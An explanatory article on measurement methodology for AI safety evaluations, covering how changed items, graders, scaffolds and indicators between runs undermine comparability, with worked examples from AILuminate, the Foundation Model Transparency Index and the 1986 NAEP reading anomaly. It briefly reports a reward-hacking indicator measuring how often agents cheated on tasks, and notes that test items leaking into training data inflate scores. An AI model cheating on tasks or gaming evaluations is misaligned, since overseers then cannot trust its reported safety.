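# Changing the indicators of an AI safety evaluation between runs, and what can still be verified afterwards

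## Indicators, evaluation cycles and three ways to verify a result

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves around some hazard, or how the company behind the model manages that hazard. The tester may ask a chatbot for help with a crime and count the refusals, set a software agent a task and see whether it cheats, or check a company's published documents against a list of yes/no questions. Because new models arrive fast, organisations repeat these tests, and policymakers and buyers read the series of scores as evidence about whether models are getting safer. The organisations often change the test between runs, usually for good reasons, such as finding that a question is ambiguous or that every model now passes. An outsider comparing last year's score with this year's then has to work out whether the model changed or the test did, which is often hard and sometimes impossible.

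The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* illustrates the pace of evaluation. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs its own safety benchmarks on each new model release and publishes the results in the tracker. Its list of reports includes five models with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026. The set of benchmarks was also growing. When Gray Swan (2026) announced the tracker on 1 December, 12 of its 17 benchmarks were new and had been developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

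### One indicator, from prompt to grade

The nonprofit MLCommons developed AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. It is a good worked example because its designers published most of the arithmetic. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which grades each chatbot overall and in twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, and unqualified medical or legal advice.

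MLCommons holds 1,000 hidden English prompts for the category of nonviolent crimes, which includes fraud, theft and hacking. Each prompt is an *item*, meaning a single prompt, task or question from which the evaluator computes a score. Some are blunt requests, while others come from an imagined user who knows a little about AI safety and adds an excuse, such as being a researcher. The testing software sends each prompt to the chatbot and saves the reply. Version 1.0 has no follow-up questions.

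The reply then goes to a *grader*, which is any code, person or language model that marks an answer or a whole run. AILuminate's grader is a group of language models plus a rule that combines their judgments into one verdict, violating or nonviolating. Under the written standard, a reply may describe fraud but not enable, encourage or endorse it. The designers prioritized catching dangerous replies and accepted that the grader would also flag a good number of harmless ones.

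In the last step, aggregation, software calculates the percentage of replies that violate the standard, S, and divides it by the same percentage for a reference system to get the relative ratio, S*. For the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring chatbots with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights (models that people can download and run themselves) and uses the worse of their two scores. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 Good, from 1.5 up to 3 Fair, and 3 or more Poor. Excellent requires that at most 0.1% of replies violate the standard, regardless of the reference score. In a made-up example, if the grader flags 12 of 1,000 replies, S is 1.2%. If the reference score is 1.6%, S* is 0.75 and the published grade is Good.

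An *indicator*, such as the violating rate for nonviolent crimes, is one thing that an evaluation scores, together with its definition and scoring rule. The *suite* is all the indicators and items that the evaluator runs together, which here means all twelve categories. The *instrument* is everything that turns behaviour into a score: the items and their wording, the grader, the software and the calculations. MLCommons could change the instrument without changing any prompts by replacing one of the models in its grader.

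Tests of agents also involve a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Gray Swan's reward hacking indicator is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the reports of November 2026 it stood at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that whether such a gap can be attributed to the model alone depends on the set-up. A comparison of models has to give each one the same scaffold, while a comparison of complete agents should count the scaffold as part of the competitor, so a developer may fairly win by building a better one. Even small parts of the scaffold matter. One parser (the code that turns a model's output into a tool call) may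 accept an attempted call that another rejects, after which the two runs diverge.

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the system under test for chatbots includes the model, any safety filters, the system prompt and the settings, and changing any of them makes a different system that needs its own run.

### When a change falls mid-cycle

A *cycle* is a series of runs whose results people mean to compare. A *release* is a frozen, numbered version of a suite. Indexes that score companies call their releases editions. A change is mid-cycle if it comes after the first run that anyone will compare with later runs.

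Before that run, MLCommons could make changes freely because no comparison was in use yet. It released version 0.5, collected feedback and used it to build version 1.0. Once it had published grades for a first group of chatbots, the same changes would have disrupted the comparison between them.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reached that point with its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations into a score that rises when a model refuses harmful requests and, with less weight, when it answers harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the first version covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, and that later versions will cover more. Because the launch scores already exist, the expansion will fall mid-cycle for anyone tracking a developer's models across versions. The index will also then measure something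 rather different, because the company left bias and manipulation out of the first version on the ground that the correct response to them is a matter of judgment.

A new version number is not enough to separate one evaluation cycle from the next. MLCommons requires anyone who publishes a grade to name the version and, as Ghosh and colleagues explain, to warn readers prominently that a grade from a retired version is out of date and should not be used to judge safety. This in effect closes one cycle and opens another. But a newspaper that puts grades from both versions on one chart treats the two cycles as one, and for its readers the indicators changed partway through that cycle.

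### Recomputable, rerunnable, comparable

People say that they can verify a result and mean quite different things by it.

- A score is *recomputable* if an outsider can derive the published number again from the stored records. That takes the saved answers, or the grader's verdicts on them, and the code that turned them into a score. Nobody has to touch the model.
- A score is *rerunnable* if an outsider can run the same evaluation on the same model again. That takes the items, the grader, any scaffold and access to the model. The new number will rarely match the old one exactly, because models answer with some randomness, so the check is whether the two agree within the noise.
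- Two scores are *comparable* if one can put the difference between them down to the things measured and not to the instrument. That takes an instrument that stayed the same, or else a link between the old one and the new, such as a *bridge run*, in which the evaluator runs the same models on both releases.

Evaluation results can stop being comparable for more than one reason. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents guidance from an international network of government institutes that includes AISI. Under this guidance, evaluators should watch both the settings under which a model produces its outputs and the criteria they use to score them.

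AILuminate scores can be comparable without being recomputable or rerunnable. After an official test, MLCommons gives even the chatbot's developer only a grade report, with no log of specific items. The formula is public and the testing software is open source, but outsiders cannot recompute the score because they do not have the grader's verdicts. They cannot rerun the test either, because MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the grader private. Two chatbots tested on the same release faced the same prompts and the same grader, so their violating rates are comparable, provided one trusts MLCommons to have run the test as described.

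An outsider who wants to check a grade independently can run the practice test, which has 12,000 prompts per language from the same pool as the official ones, and use an openly available grader such as Llama Guard. MLCommons expects the practice test to behave broadly like the official test, so it would probably expose a grossly wrong grade. It is less likely to show whether a chatbot near the border between Good and Fair was graded correctly.

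Outsiders may also be able to recompute two scores without being able to tell which model is better. Suppose a laboratory publishes every transcript and every verdict, then switches to a stricter grader for its next model. Outsiders can recompute both scores exactly, but the difference between them reflects both the change of model and the change of grader. Something like this happened on a small scale in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models behind its Intelligence Index, which measures capability, not safety. Scores rose slightly, which the company attributed to more robust grading. A reader who compared a July score with a slightly higher one from late August could not have told from the two numbers whether the newer model was any better.

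Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark tests safeguards with just over 1,010 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons and terrorism. Scale AI has released 500 of them, which anyone can run on an open-weight model and run again next year. But the leaderboard score also depends on the private prompts, so a score from the public prompts alone is not strictly comparable with it.

Sometimes conditions outside the test change. FrontierCyber, built by the security laboratory Irregular, tests models on real phones, databases and networks with no planted bugs. These systems get updated, and a bug that was secret one week may be public the next. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), Irregular addresses this by pinning every evaluation to a timestamped snapshot of the exact challenges, system versions, checks and scoring rules. That should make it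 much easier to recompute results and rerun the evaluation. But once a bug has been published, a later model that has read about it faces an easier task on the same snapshot.

### Kinds of change

What a change does to old results depends on which part of the instrument it touches.

| Kind of change | Example | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators added or removed | Twelve new benchmarks join Gray Swan's tracker | Comparability of any total or average; indicators that stay the same keep theirs |
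| Wording or rubric changed | Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a graded scale may replace the yes/no verdict | Comparability; also rerunning, if the evaluator does not keep the old text available |
| Grader changed | Artificial Analysis upgrades its grader models | Comparability; also rerunning, once the old grader is gone |
| Scaffold or infrastructure changed | A vendor updates a system that FrontierCyber uses as a target | Rerunning and comparability |
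| Aggregation changed | A better small open model becomes AILuminate's reference | Comparability of the headline grade; also recomputing, if the new formula or reference value stays unpublished |

Comparability is at risk in every row, but the changes differ in what remains to restore it. A changed aggregation is the easiest to repair, because anyone who has the component scores can apply the old formula to the new numbers. After a change of grader or rubric, the evaluator can *re-grade*, that is, score the saved answers again without running the model. A change of scaffold is harder to repair, because the agent would have taken different steps with different tools, and re-grading the old transcripts cannot show what those steps would have been.

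The change in the AILuminate row can happen without anyone editing anything. The chatbot from the earlier example gives violating replies 1.2% of the time. If new small models bring the reference down from 1.6% to 0.7%, the chatbot's ratio rises from 0.75 to about 1.7 and its grade falls from Good to Fair, even though its replies are the same. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, since they expect the reference to improve and the standard to rise with it. The grade compares a chatbot with the best small open models of the day, so a falling grade does not by itself show that the chatbot has become more dangerous.

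### Private test sets and withdrawn models

Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled evaluation to a wind tunnel, in which engineers test two wings under the same flow of air. An engineer who doubts last year's figures can usually put the same wing back into the same tunnel, but someone checking an AI evaluation from outside may not have access to either the original system or the original test setup.

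Evaluators keep their test items private for good reasons, but this means outsiders can learn of a change only if the evaluator announces it. Gray Swan withholds its items to keep them out of training data, because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer. MLCommons also hides its grader, since a developer who had it could build it into the chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score. Items from chemical, biological or cyber tests could also help an attacker. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for openness about methods while withholding such material. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test, and it promises to note prompt changes in each release. Gray Swan keeps a public changelog. Both practices help, but outsiders still have to trust the operator to report changes accurately.

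Evaluators also need to replace some prompts in a private set from time to time, because testing can expose them. To test a chatbot over the internet, MLCommons has to send the prompts to a server run by the vendor or a hosting service, and it warns that anyone who records them there may let them get into later training data. Each replacement risks making results less comparable with those from earlier runs.

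Developers of closed models retire old versions when newer ones replace them, and outsiders can then no longer run the old model. Until then, the developer still controls access. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own endpoint, the address to which a program sends its requests, and Ghosh and colleagues note that such access lets a developer add its own safeguards. A rerun under the same model name may therefore test a somewhat different system. Open-weight models are easier to retest because anyone can keep a copy, but Zhu and colleagues report that identical weights and inputs can give different outputs under different inference engines, the programs that run the model.

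A bridge run can only be done by someone who has both the old and the new items and access to a model that took the old test. Usually only the operator has the items, and only the developer can keep a closed model running. Once the developer switches that model off, the operator can no longer use it to connect the two releases.

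## Why a changed indicator breaks a comparison

Suppose an evaluator reports the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. Model A scores 90% on release 1 of the suite. The evaluator then revises the suite, and A's successor, model B, scores 84% on release 2. A chart of these scores would show a 6-point drop, but the evaluator also needs A's score on release 2 to tell whether B is less safe.

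### The missing score

Write S(A,1) for A's score on release 1, S(B,2) for B's score on release 2, and so on. The observed change then splits into two parts:

S(B,2) − S(A,1) = [S(B,2) − S(A,2)] + [S(A,2) − S(A,1)]

The equation holds for any scores because S(A,2) is added once and subtracted once. The difference S(B,2) − S(A,2) compares the two models on the same release, which is what most readers want to know. The difference S(A,2) − S(A,1) compares A with itself, so apart from random noise it reflects only the change of release.

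Model A's published score is 90% on release 1, and model B's is 84% on release 2. If A would score 80% on release 2, B is 4 points better than A and the new release is 10 points harder for A, so the model improved even though its published score fell. If A would score 95% on release 2, B is 11 points worse and the new release is 5 points easier for A. Both cases fit the published scores, and no further detail about those two runs can show which is true. A's score on release 2 has to come from a bridge run or, if only the grader changed, from re-grading A's saved answers.

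Even with that score, the evaluator learns only the total effect of the revision. If they replace the items and the grader together and then run A once on the new release, they learn that the instrument became 10 points harder but not which change made it harder.

### When a new release affects models differently

Now suppose the evaluator also runs B on release 1, and it scores 88%.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Effect of the new release |
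|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| Model B | 88% | 84% | −4 |
| B minus A | −2 | +4 | |

B is better than A on release 2 and worse on release 1. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the instrument depends on the model. The interaction here is 6 points, which is the difference between −10 and −4 and also between −2 and +4.

This can happen even when neither release is flawed. Suppose each release has 200 items, some of them blunt requests and the rest requests disguised with an excuse. Release 1 has 160 blunt and 40 disguised requests, and release 2 has 80 and 120. A handles 95% of the blunt requests safely and 70% of the disguised ones, while B handles 90% and 80%. These figures produce all four scores in the table. B is 5 points worse than A on blunt requests and 10 points better on disguised ones, and the releases measure partly different things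 because they mix the two kinds in different proportions.

This is why no single correction works for every model. Suppose an evaluator sees that A scores 10 points lower on release 2, and adds 10 points to all later scores to continue the old chart. B would then appear at 94% on the old scale, although it scores 88% on release 1. Adding 4 points, the right correction for B, would put A at 84% instead of 90%.

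Education researchers face the same problem when the mix of pupils changes between tests. Beaton and Chromy (2007) studied the reading and mathematics scores of American 13-year-olds in four assessment years. A national average can change because pupils improve or because the make-up of the school population changes. Their method, partitioning analysis, splits the difference between two averages into a proficiency effect, a population effect and a joint effect. Applied to kinds of request instead of groups of pupils, it splits the 6-point fall into −2 for the new model on the old mix, −10 for the old model on the new mix, and +6 for the joint effect. An evaluator who runs only A on both releases cannot measure the joint effect, because it is part of B's apparent gain of 4.

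Some interactions depend on the scale. Suppose a new release doubles every model's failure rate, so that one model goes from failing 2% of items to 4% and another from 20% to 40%. The second model's rate rises by far more percentage points, but halving the new rate is the right correction for both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found that the scale mattered for six models with scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In a line fitted from old scores to new ones, a slope of 1 means that one constant shift fits every model. The slope was 1.31 on plain percentages but 0.98 on the logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Rescaling cannot remove the interaction in the example of A and B, however, because B is ahead on one release and behind on the other on any scale that keeps scores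 in order.

METR's revision of its time horizons shows a milder interaction. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. A model's time horizon is the estimated length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For seven models with results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1, Costa found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, if one model's horizon was 16 times another's on the old version, it would be about 28 times as long on the new one, so multiplying every old horizon by the same factor would misplace some models. But seven models provide little evidence, and the interval nearly reaches 1, the slope at which a single factor would work. Costa estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would require about 31 models with scores on both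 versions.

Zhu and colleagues point out that anyone who adds a score from a revised benchmark to an older ranking assumes the revision affects all candidates about equally. They would present two releases as one linked series only if bridge runs show roughly uniform shifts and stable rankings. They focus mainly on agent benchmarks and leave safety evaluations for further study. Uneven effects may well be more common in safety evaluations, because developers train their models to resist known attacks, so a release with new attacks will affect each model differently depending on what its developer covered.

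### What 200 items can show

The example has so far treated the scores as exact. If the items are a random draw from a larger pool of possible prompts, a score of p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 items, that is 2.1 points for A's 90% and 2.6 points for B's 84%. The standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6.6. The 6-point fall on the chart is not clearly distinguishable from no change, even before considering any change in the instrument.

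Running both models on release 2 helps because they then face the same items, and only the items on which they differ affect the gap between their scores. Suppose A fails 20 items that B handles safely, and B fails 12 that A handles safely. B leads by 8 items, or 4 points, but the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so B may not be better at all. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,500 items.

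The effect of the release on A is easier to establish. If the releases share no items, A's loss of 10 points has a margin of error of about 7 points. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the test became harder, but not that the model became safer. The interaction is the hardest to establish because it combines the errors of all four scores. If those errors are independent, its margin is nearly 10 points, so a table like the one above could show a reversal between A and B that is only noise.

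Using more items would shrink these margins but not remove the effect of changing the release. With 20,000 items per release, the 6-point fall would have a margin of about 0.7 points, but it would still combine a gain of 4 points with a loss of 10.

### Choosing a definition after seeing the results

The evaluator can also introduce an error by choosing the new definition after seeing how it changes B's score. Any indicator involves small choices, such as whether a partial refusal counts as safe and which ambiguous items to drop. Suppose 10 variants of the indicator are equally valid, and each would give B's true rate of 84% on average, with an independent standard error of 2.6 points. The error in a variant picked in advance is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. But if the evaluator computes all 10 and publishes the highest, B's published rate will on average be about 1.5 standard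 errors too high, or about 88%.

The figure of 1.5 (more exactly 1.54) is the average of the largest of 10 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 2 draws it is 0.56, for 5 it is 1.16 and for 100 it is 2.5. Choosing the best of only 5 alternatives therefore inflates a result nearly half as much as choosing the best of 100.

Real variants rarely have independent errors, because they usually score the same answers to mostly the same items. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error can be split into a part that all 10 variants share and a part of its own. The shared part shifts all the variants equally, so it adds nothing to the bias from choosing among them. The separate part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors, so the bias shrinks to 1.54 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors. That is 1.1 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.5 at 0.9, or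 1.3 points for B.

Choosing between variants of an indicator after seeing the results can still bias the comparison, because the variants may not be equally valid. A rubric that accepts partial refusals gives a higher score than one that rejects them, however many items the suite has. Picking the lenient rubric after seeing the results adds that difference to the bias from chance.

A team can make the same selection in good faith, one step at a time, if it rechecks its rubric whenever a score looks too low and leaves the rubric alone when the score looks right. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers switch outcomes after seeing the data.

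A bridge run does not fully remove this bias. If the evaluator chose a definition because it happened to suit B's answers, A benefits less from it, or not at all, and B's lead comes out too large. A better remedy is to settle the definition before running both models on fresh items.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17, provides a well-documented case of a changed test. In the 1980s the Educational Testing Service ran it for the US Education Department. Its 1986 reading results showed a steep drop from 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports a slight improvement for 13-year-olds over the same period.

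NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, did not believe the drop in reading scores was real. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported his argument that everyone would have noticed a decline of that size. Scores in the other subjects looked normal, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline in reading on their own tests. NAEP held back the trend report it had planned for September 1987. This check worked because the fall was too large to believe, and NAEP would probably have published an error of a point or two as part of the trend.

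Much of what had changed looked minor. The assessors had reused questions from 1984 but put them in a different context, and Zwick (1992) attributes the drop in part to changes in the order of the items. An outside panel found that the 1986 test had also taken place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one, and that pupils had to answer more background questions. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, describes bridge samples in 1982, 1984 and 1986 for which NAEP kept conditions similar to those of earlier assessments, but evidently they were not similar enough. Language models can also be sensitive to context. Costa cites research in which repeated measurements of their behaviour changed with the order of the items and the conversation history.

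Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not the changes to the assessment. They concluded that the existing data were not enough to estimate the effect of those changes. The score they needed was missing because the pupils of 1984 had never taken the 1986 test, and by then it was too late to give it to them. An evaluator has the same problem when a developer has switched off the model that was tested earlier.

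In 1988, NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 tests to a sample of that year's students. Because these students all came from the same year, a difference between their results on the two tests could not come from a change in achievement since 1984. But this design measures the new test's effect on the students of 1988. Using it to correct the 1986 results assumes that the effect was the same two years earlier, with no interaction between test and year.

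Some evidence cast doubt on that assumption. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the outside panel noticed a much wider gap between weak and strong readers in 1986 than in 1984, and that most of its members thought the changes had mainly hurt weaker students. If so, the size of the effect depended on who took the test. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high, because school reforms in 1983 may have led more weak students to drop out before being tested at 17.

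One panel member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the declines were real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change that fast. He also complained that an assessment is not much use if people respond to a surprising result by looking for other explanations. Changing a test between runs creates this problem, since people would have doubted even a real decline.

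Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the final analysis, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, in 1990. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, it concluded that reading proficiency had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drop NAEP first saw probably came from asking the old questions in a new context. Chall may therefore have been partly right that there was a decline, though slow changes in teaching don't easily explain a full recovery within two years. The report said the results were still not fully understood, and NAEP continued to leave the 1986 scores out of its trends.

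The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended using new items for long-term trends only after they had been in two consecutive assessments. NAEP went further by separating its main assessment from its long-term trend assessment. According to Kolen, the main assessment could adapt to new ideas about teaching and testing, while the trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures.

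The two assessments did not always agree. Kolen compared boys' and girls' scores on the 1996 science tests, measuring the gap in units of half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. At the median, boys led by 0.34 units among 13-year-olds on the trend assessment, but by only 0.13 among eighth-graders on the main one. Kolen suggests that the trend assessment's heavier use of multiple-choice questions may be partly responsible. The groups were also not identical, since the trend assessment sampled by age and the main one by school grade.

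Keeping a test fixed does not guarantee comparability either. Kolen cites Zwick's example of an acid rain question that NAEP used in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils knew more science. The difficulty of a safety prompt can change in the same way once later models have trained on text that discusses it.

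## Adding and removing indicators

NAEP kept testing reading while it changed the test. Organisations that score AI companies often go further and change which indicators they score. This can alter the result even if they leave every old question unchanged.

Suppose an index gives one point for each of ten yes/no indicators. Company A satisfies seven of them and company B six, so A leads by 70% to 60%. The publisher then adds five indicators on a new topic. A satisfies one of these and B satisfies four, so A now has 8 points out of 15, or 53%, and B has 10, or 67%. B now leads, although neither company did anything different on the original ten indicators.

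The addition cut the weight of each old indicator from 10% of the score to 6.7%. In general, with k old indicators and m added ones:

new score = k/(k + m) × score on the old indicators + m/(k + m) × score on the added ones

B overtakes A whenever it leads by more points on the added indicators than it trails by on the old ones. Here, B leads by three points on the new topic and trails by one on the rest.

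Removing indicators can mislead in a different way. Publishers have a good reason to drop an indicator that every company satisfies, because it no longer distinguishes between them. But if this publisher drops two such indicators from the original ten, A falls from 70% to 62.5% and B from 60% to 50%, so on a chart both companies seem to have got worse.

An outsider can cancel out the effect of adding or removing indicators by counting only those that appear in both runs. This works only if the publisher releases the result for each indicator and keeps enough of the old ones.

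### The number of indicators as a statement of priorities

When every indicator counts for one point, a topic's weight is the number of indicators it has. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of foundation models (large models on which other products are built) on 100 yes/no indicators of what they disclose, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 20 indicators concern training data, nine concern computing power and its environmental effects, and one concerns whistleblower protection. Training data therefore counts 20 times as much as whistleblower protection in the total score, though the index team may not think it matters 20 times as much.

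Splitting or merging indicators changes an evaluation's priorities even if the topics stay the same. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split an old indicator on data sources into two, one on the languages in the data and one on the subject areas. It also merged three groups of indicators, on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, into one group of five indicators.

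A topic's influence on the ranking also depends on how much companies differ on it. All 13 companies in the 2025 edition disclose their terms of use, and none discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so neither indicator affects the order of the companies. The 34 upstream indicators, which cover the resources that go into a model, affect the order most. Scores on them had a standard deviation of 9.9 points, compared with 8.8 for the 36 downstream indicators, which cover use and impact, and 6.2 for the 30 on the model itself.

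A publisher can limit how much new indicators reduce the weight of old ones by averaging the scores within each topic and then averaging the topic scores. A new indicator then reduces the weight of only the old indicators on the same topic. But someone still has to choose the topics, and weighting them equally is also a judgment about priorities.

### The same 100 indicators, with different evidence

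For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the index team searched for public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies contest the scores. The average score was 37 out of 100 and the highest was 54. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team kept all 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports answering each one. Fourteen companies did, of which eight had been in the first edition and six were new, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). The average score rose to 58 and the highest to 85.

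The indicators had not changed, so they could not have caused the rise. Much of it came from new disclosures in the developers' reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025), each developer disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer roughly half of their points. Some of the new information was substantial, such as the computing power several companies had used for training, while some only settled a question, as when companies explained that they did not use human labour to create training data.

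This information did become public, so in one sense transparency improved. But the 2023 edition measured what companies had published without being asked, as far as the team could find it, while the 2024 edition measured what they would publish when researchers sent them 100 specific questions. A company could gain many points without becoming more open in its ordinary dealings with customers or regulators.

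The 2023 search probably missed some information too. In 2025, as a check, the team had an AI agent search for the same information as its human researchers on six companies. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information the agent had missed on eight. An extra document does not always earn a point, and in 2023 the companies could point out omissions before publication. Still, some of the rise in 2024 may have occurred because companies knew where to find their own documents.

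### The rewritten indicators of 2025

The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. Wan and colleagues count 55 of its 100 indicators as completely new and nine as unchanged. They made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

The totals for the three large domains hardly moved. Upstream went from 32 indicators to 34, model from 33 to 30 and downstream from 35 to 36. Within the domains much more changed:

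- Upstream gained questions on synthetic data, on how companies process data, on the cost of building the model and on the organisation chart of the teams involved.
- The model domain gained questions on how developers prevent theft of the model, on risk thresholds and on which agent protocols (standards by which software agents communicate) the model supports. Earlier indicators on risks, limitations and trustworthiness shrank into a single group.
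- Downstream gained a group of seven indicators on monitoring after release, such as safe harbor for outside researchers and the reporting of misuse, and a group of three on accountability. It lost direct questions about impact, such as which sectors of the economy a model affects, in favour of questions about products and users. Questions about how a company justifies its enforcement of usage rules, and how users can appeal, gave way to questions about how often it enforces them and how rules vary by region.

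The team also moved indicators on model updates and distribution from the downstream domain to the model domain, so even the domain scores are hard to compare between years. Meta's score for the model domain fell by 13 points between 2024 and 2025, but the domain contained different indicators in each year.

Most of the changes had sensible reasons. The team found it was awarding points for useless disclosures, such as a statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". Under the old indicator, a developer could earn the point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. It now has to disclose the capabilities it specifically trained for in the last stage of development. The team also made explicit that an evaluation counts as reproducible only if the company releases both code and prompts. Other changes updated the indicators to reflect newer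 technology, or shifted their focus from the models to the companies that make them.

Some of these changes made points easier to get. Where companies had disclosed almost nothing, the team narrowed its questions, asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. It also began to award a point to developers that say they lack a piece of information and name the party that has it. For example, a developer that rents its computers may have to ask the cloud provider how much energy they used. So readers cannot assume that the new edition was stricter overall, or by how much.

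### Did transparency decline?

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four members of the index team, presents the fall as a decline in transparency and mentions the change in criteria only briefly. The paper by Wan and colleagues is more careful and lists different indicators, companies and reporting methods as possible causes.

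The companies are the easiest of these to hold constant. Nine were in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
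| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

The scores of these nine fell by about 6 points on average. The other 11 points of the 17-point drop come from the change in who was scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5, while the five developers that left had averaged about 63 the year before, including the top score of 85. The newcomers' low scores are some evidence about the state of the industry in 2025, but they can't show a decline because nobody had scored those companies in 2024.

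The team also changed how it gathered evidence. In 2024 it scored only companies that agreed to write a report. In 2025 only seven agreed, and the team wrote reports for six others from public sources. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54, and the other six average 25. Some of this gap is probably due to the method, since the team cannot find what a company has never published. Some of it is probably real, since a company that declines to write a report may well be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing the groups on six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as open weights or a change log, so it should not matter who wrote the report. Companies that wrote their own reports satisfied 4.6 of the six indicators on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. The second group therefore does seem less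 transparent, but the gap is much narrower than on the whole index, and the comparison is limited to six indicators and 13 companies.

Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell from 56.0 to 54.1. Five of the seven scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset their losses.

Mistral's result shows how much a score can depend on the method. Mistral lost 37 points, including all 15 of its upstream points, and was one of the two companies in the table that stopped writing their own reports. A company's own report helps most on the upstream indicators. On 59% of them, only companies that had written their own reports scored a point. Declining to write a report is itself a loss of transparency, but if that explains the drop, Mistral lost points on many indicators at once because of a single decision.

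The best test would compare the nine companies in both editions on the nine indicators that the team kept. Wan and colleagues compare the disclosures on these indicators in words and give examples of companies disclosing less than before, but they do not publish a total. Because the team releases scored reports, an outsider should be able to compute one. The total would be a rough measure, because a single changed answer would move a company's score by 11 points out of 100 and the nine indicators do not represent the other 91.

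The examples are still the best evidence of a decline, because they do not depend on how the indicators are counted. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, with emissions of 2 to 300 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. In 2025 it gave none of these figures, pointing instead to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes, and it stopped disclosing the size of its training data. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider and no longer does. Meta had described the categories of harmful behaviour it trained Llama 2 to avoid, but for Llama 4 it disclosed nothing similar and published no technical report.

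Some losses of detail did not change the scores. AI21 Labs once listed 768 processors of one type and 2,048 of another. It now reports about 1,500 processors in a 60:40 mix and still gets the point for hardware. The score on a yes/no indicator can stay the same after such a loss, even if the indicator's wording never changes.

But listing the losses does not show that they outweigh the gains. Wan and colleagues report, for instance, that eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their models from theft, and that the index prompted some of these disclosures. The indicator for this disclosure is new, so there is no 2024 score to compare.

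Participation also fell, and measuring it doesn't depend on which indicators were used. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of contacted companies agreed to write a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. The team contacted a partly different list of companies in 2025, including more Chinese ones, which may explain some of the drop. But only seven of the 14 companies that wrote reports in 2024 did so again in 2025.

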